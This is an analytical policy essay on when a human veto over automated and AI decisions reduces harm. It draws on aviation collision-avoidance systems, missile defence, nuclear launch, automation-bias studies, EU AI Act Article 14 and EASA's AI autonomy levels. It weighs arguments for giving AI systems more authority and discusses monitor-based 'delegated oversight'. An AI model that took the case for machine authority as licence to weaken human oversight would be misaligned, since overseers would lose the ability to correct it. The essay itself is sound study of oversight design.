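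## What the aviation record can and cannot show about human control of AI

Pilots have made some encounters more dangerous by disobeying TCAS, but flight-control software has also endangered some flights by overruling pilots, so both sides of the debate about human control of AI can cite aviation. The record is more useful for working out when a human veto is valuable, which depends on how often the machine is wrong, whether a person can tell in time, and whether a mistaken veto does more harm than an uncorrected machine error.

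### Two conclusions from a weak human veto

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* cites the example of American F-15 pilots who shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994 after misidentifying them by eye. People have little time to make a good decision about a moving target that looks threatening, and under that pressure they tend to overlook relevant information. An autonomous weapon could, in theory, decide faster and more accurately. A similar argument led to automated defences such as the Patriot missile system and Israel's Iron Dome.

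A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *When does human oversight become the bottleneck*, argues that if a machine became demonstrably better than people at certain targeting decisions, requiring human approval could cause more casualties. TCAS offers some support for this, since pilots who trusted their eyes over a resolution advisory have put two aircraft at risk.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. Its *AI Safety and Automation Bias* examines automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. One of its three case studies compares how Airbus and Boeing designed their cockpits, and another compares the Patriot with the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system. CSET concludes that a human in the loop can't prevent all accidents, and that organisations that work to reduce the bias can still have mishaps, especially when people are under stress.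 It recommends that organisations keep their policies in line with what the technology can do, but does not propose removing the human.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, also argues that human supervision of weapons is weak, because machines act too fast and the people watching them end up approving whatever the machines propose. But it argues that the machines can't be trusted either. A targeting algorithm trained in one environment can be wrong with high confidence in another, and neither the operators nor the system can reliably detect the error in time. Enemies can also corrupt the system's data or jam its sensors.

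People on both sides can therefore accept that the veto often fails and still disagree about whether to give the machine more authority or restrict where people use it.

### When a veto reduces harm

Suppose that a machine acts unless a person stops it. The person prevents harm by stopping mistaken actions and causes harm by stopping correct ones. On average, the veto helps if:

e × c × A > (1 − e) × w × B

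Here e is the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that the person catches, and w is the share of correct decisions that the person cancels. A is the harm from a mistaken action, and B is the harm from cancelling a correct one.

Suppose a machine is wrong in 1% of 10,000 decisions, and a person with a veto catches half of its errors but also cancels 2% of its correct decisions. The person stops 50 mistaken actions and 198 correct ones. The veto makes things worse if a mistaken cancellation does as much harm as a mistaken action, but it is well worth having if a mistaken action does 100 times as much harm.

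For TCAS, the harms are reversed, with B much larger than A, and c is low because pilots can seldom recognise a needless resolution advisory (RA).

The person must also be more accurate as the machine becomes more accurate. If only one of the machine's decisions in 1,000 is wrong, the person still catches half of the errors, and cancelling a correct decision does as much harm as letting an error through, then a veto reduces harm only if the person cancels fewer than about one in 2,000 correct decisions. Rare errors are probably harder to catch too, because the person gets little practice.

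### Experiments on people who oversee AI

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews several older studies of AI-assisted decisions, which give some idea of how well people catch errors. In one experiment, a computer's risk score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions because participants anchored on the number.

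In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. This is the most worrying of these results for human oversight, because oversight is meant to catch the machine's errors.

Stevenson's 2018 study found that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their old decisions. A short trial of oversight could therefore measure behaviour that doesn't last.

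These studies don't settle whether human override improves decisions. The AI they tested is years old, and people received advice and then decided for themselves, which is a different job from interrupting a machine that is already acting. The Georgia Tech simulator experiments came closer to that job, since pilots could disconnect an autopilot that was flying a TCAS resolution advisory.

A better experiment would give some supervisors a working veto and others none, insert known machine errors at a realistic rate, and count the harm from both machine and human mistakes. It would have to run long enough for the supervisors to become bored or complacent.

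### Missile defence and nuclear launch compared with aviation

Shooting down missiles or rockets heading for a ship, base or town is a fast defensive task that an AI system could perform. The table compares this task with aviation and with a decision to launch nuclear weapons.

| | Collision avoidance in aviation | Defence against incoming missiles | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Avoid an aircraft or the ground | Destroy objects heading for a defended place | Decide whether, when and against what to use nuclear weapons |
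| Time to act | From under a second to about 35 seconds | Seconds to a few minutes | Minutes if a state launches on warning, much longer if its weapons can survive an attack |
| Agreed goal | Almost complete agreement | The defenders agree, but the attacker works against them | Disputed, even within a government |
| Measurable outcome | Distance from the other aircraft or the ground | Interception, and later the identity of the target | No way to compare the result with the alternative |
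| Realistic tests | Many test flights and simulations | Live firings and combat, although enemies change tactics | Exercises only |
| Known failure modes | Many, though accidents revealed some of them | Misidentification, decoys and jamming | False warnings, but little is known about how an enemy would respond |
| Extent of the action | Normally small and brief | One or more interceptors, often impossible to recall | Irreversible |
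| Cost of a false activation | Usually small, but sometimes injuries or a crash | A wasted interceptor or a friendly aircraft shot down | Possibly millions of deaths |

Missile defence shares the features that made the case for TCAS and Auto GCAS strong: a narrow task, little time and a measurable result. The main differences are the presence of an enemy and the consequences of a mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In ordinary collision avoidance, a false RA or a needless pull-up does not destroy anything by itself.

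The aviation precedent therefore best supports automatic fire in airspace closed to friendly aircraft, against objects whose path alone shows that they are a threat, such as rockets falling towards a town. A commander can decide in advance when to switch the automatic mode on. The precedent supports automatic fire against aircraft much less, because the system has to infer who is flying and what they intend.

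For nuclear launch, nearly every row of the table counts against using the precedent. Even the shortage of time is partly a choice, because a state that plans to launch before enemy warheads land has only minutes, while one whose submarines can survive an attack can wait for better evidence. At Überlingen, waiting would have left two aircraft on a collision course. After a nuclear warning, waiting by mistake is usually safer than launching by mistake, because leaders who wait can still retaliate but can't recall a missile once it is launched.

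The forum post's counterexample is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in 1983 judged that an early-warning system's report of an American missile attack was false. He was right, and may have prevented a nuclear war. His job was to report the warning, not to launch missiles, and his superiors might also have doubted it, so we can't know how much depended on him. The case is also famous because of its outcome, like the accidents investigators study. But an officer under a rule like the one for TCAS would have had to treat the warning as real.

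The rarity of real attacks is also a problem for any automatic decision. Suppose, for illustration, that false warnings come once every 10 years and real attacks once every 1,000. Over 1,000 years, there would be 100 false warnings and one real attack. An AI that judged 99% of each correctly would still act on about one false warning for every real attack. Engineers could not establish even that accuracy from experience, because they have no real attacks to test the AI on.

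The best argument for automatic retaliation is that it deters an enemy who might otherwise attack in the hope of killing the leaders before they can respond. The aviation record provides no evidence about that kind of deterrence, because a potential collision with terrain or another aircraft involves no enemy deciding whether to attack.

A human veto alone does not make a nuclear decision safe. A leader with five minutes and one source of warning may approve whatever the system recommends, which is ARI's objection to supervised weapons. More time and independent sources of warning would make the leader's judgement a better safeguard.

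### The November 2026 dispute

Leaders of AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 about how many decisions people should hand over to AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

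Rivals objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will, and wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposed letting AI govern but was more open to letting it perform tasks such as driving a car (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will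 to AI*, 2026). Anthropic said it trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei's distinction between governing and performing a task fits the aviation record reasonably well, but "life-critical" is too broad a test because it would cover a nuclear launch as well as a TCAS resolution advisory. The rivals' general defence of human agency doesn't settle whether the person on the spot should have a veto. People chose TCAS's purposes and wrote its rules, yet the crew must still obey it.

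Some who favour handing decisions to AI give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Those statistics would be good evidence about the car as a whole, but like Airbus's accident rates, they would not by themselves show whether the person inside should be able to override it in an emergency.

### The oversight duty in Article 14

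The EU's AI Act sets out its main rule on human control in Article 14, which applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, credit and education. The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
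- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system in a safe state.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a human who can override the system but need not always be present. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who must approve every decision from an overseer who can step in, and interprets Article 14 as requiring an overseer. An approver who rubber-stamps each decision provides no real protection, so a capable overseer may protect people better. The Act does require approval in one case. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a remote biometric identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Requiring this is reasonable where there is time to check.

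Auto GCAS would fit the model of human oversight in Article 14 of the EU AI Act fairly well, because the pilot can cancel its manoeuvre. European pilots are able to override a TCAS resolution advisory but are generally not allowed to. Article 14 requires this ability only "as appropriate and proportionate", and does not specify whether another law may require the overseer to obey the system. A hard limit that the crew can't quickly switch off would be harder to reconcile with Article 14.

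The effect of a stop button also depends on what the system is doing when someone presses it. Stopping a system that sorts job applications leaves the applications waiting, but stopping Auto GCAS during a recovery could leave an unconscious pilot diving toward the ground. Designers of fast systems have to decide what the safe state is before they can provide a way to reach it.

The dermatology result suggests a gap in the law, since people who know about automation bias may still be unable to resist it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overseers train on cases where the machine is known to be wrong, see its confidence and limits when they decide, and face no career penalty for overriding it. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) warns that adding a human is not a complete solution, because people have overseen algorithms poorly.

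*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. The TCAS record supports using experiments, or at least monitoring systems in service. A checklist would have confirmed that the rule and the training existed, but it took radar data to show how often crews responded too weakly.

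The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply before late 2027. Until then, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, only contracts can settle whether a human fallback is real. The Act also exempts systems used solely for military purposes, so its human oversight requirement, Article 14, would not govern missile defence or nuclear launch.

### How EASA classifies AI

Under Article 108 of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108*), the EU must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. EASA issued its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and expects the new rules to maintain the current level of safety. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply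 the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority the human keeps. The details below come from its second concept paper on the subject (March 2024), except the description of Level 0, which comes from a summary that EASA (2026) gave to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

| Level | What the AI does | Human authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Not affected |
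| 1A | Gathers or analyses information for the user | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose | Full |
| 2A | Acts under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts while the user supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts a human who can override it when safety requires | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no human involved | None |

The scheme does not cover conventional rule-based software such as today's TCAS, but applying it to familiar systems reveals a weakness. A hand-flown RA would fall under Level 1B, where the pilot has "full" authority, because the pilot moves the controls, even though the pilot is legally required to obey the RA. Auto GCAS would probably be Level 2B because the pilot can intervene, but an unconscious pilot cannot, which in effect makes it Level 3B.

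EASA does ask about this in the 2026 summary. It warns that just putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. Boeing's assumption that crews would stop a faulty MCAS in time would have failed that test.

The 2024 paper calls for evidence that a system with machine learning is at least as safe as an equivalent conventional one. Developers should define the conditions in which the system is meant to work and detect data from outside them. They should identify how it can fail, estimate conservatively how often, and allow for it to do worse on new data than in tests. If they rely on duplicate parts, they should check that the parts don't make the same errors, as the frozen sensors on Lufthansa 1829 did. Monitoring should continue after the system enters service.

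EASA did not yet consider this evidence good enough for the most critical uses. Under the 2024 paper, it would initially accept no machine learning at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft systems, which apply where a failure could be catastrophic or nearly so. This is stricter than a rule requiring only human authority, because it would also exclude a highly critical system that the pilot could override.

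In June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of its AI guidance, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). According to a blog summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft would also let an AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall qualify for an assurance requirement one level lower, except where its failure would be most catastrophic. But proving a net benefit requires the kind of data that is missing for Auto GCAS.

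The other idea is "delegated oversight", in which an independent system monitors the AI in place of a human. EASA intends this to satisfy Article 14, but the article calls for oversight by "natural persons". Aviation rules only have to take Article 14 into account, so EASA may still be able to allow delegated oversight. The independent system would need to fail in different ways from the AI it monitors, and people would still have to decide when to trust it.
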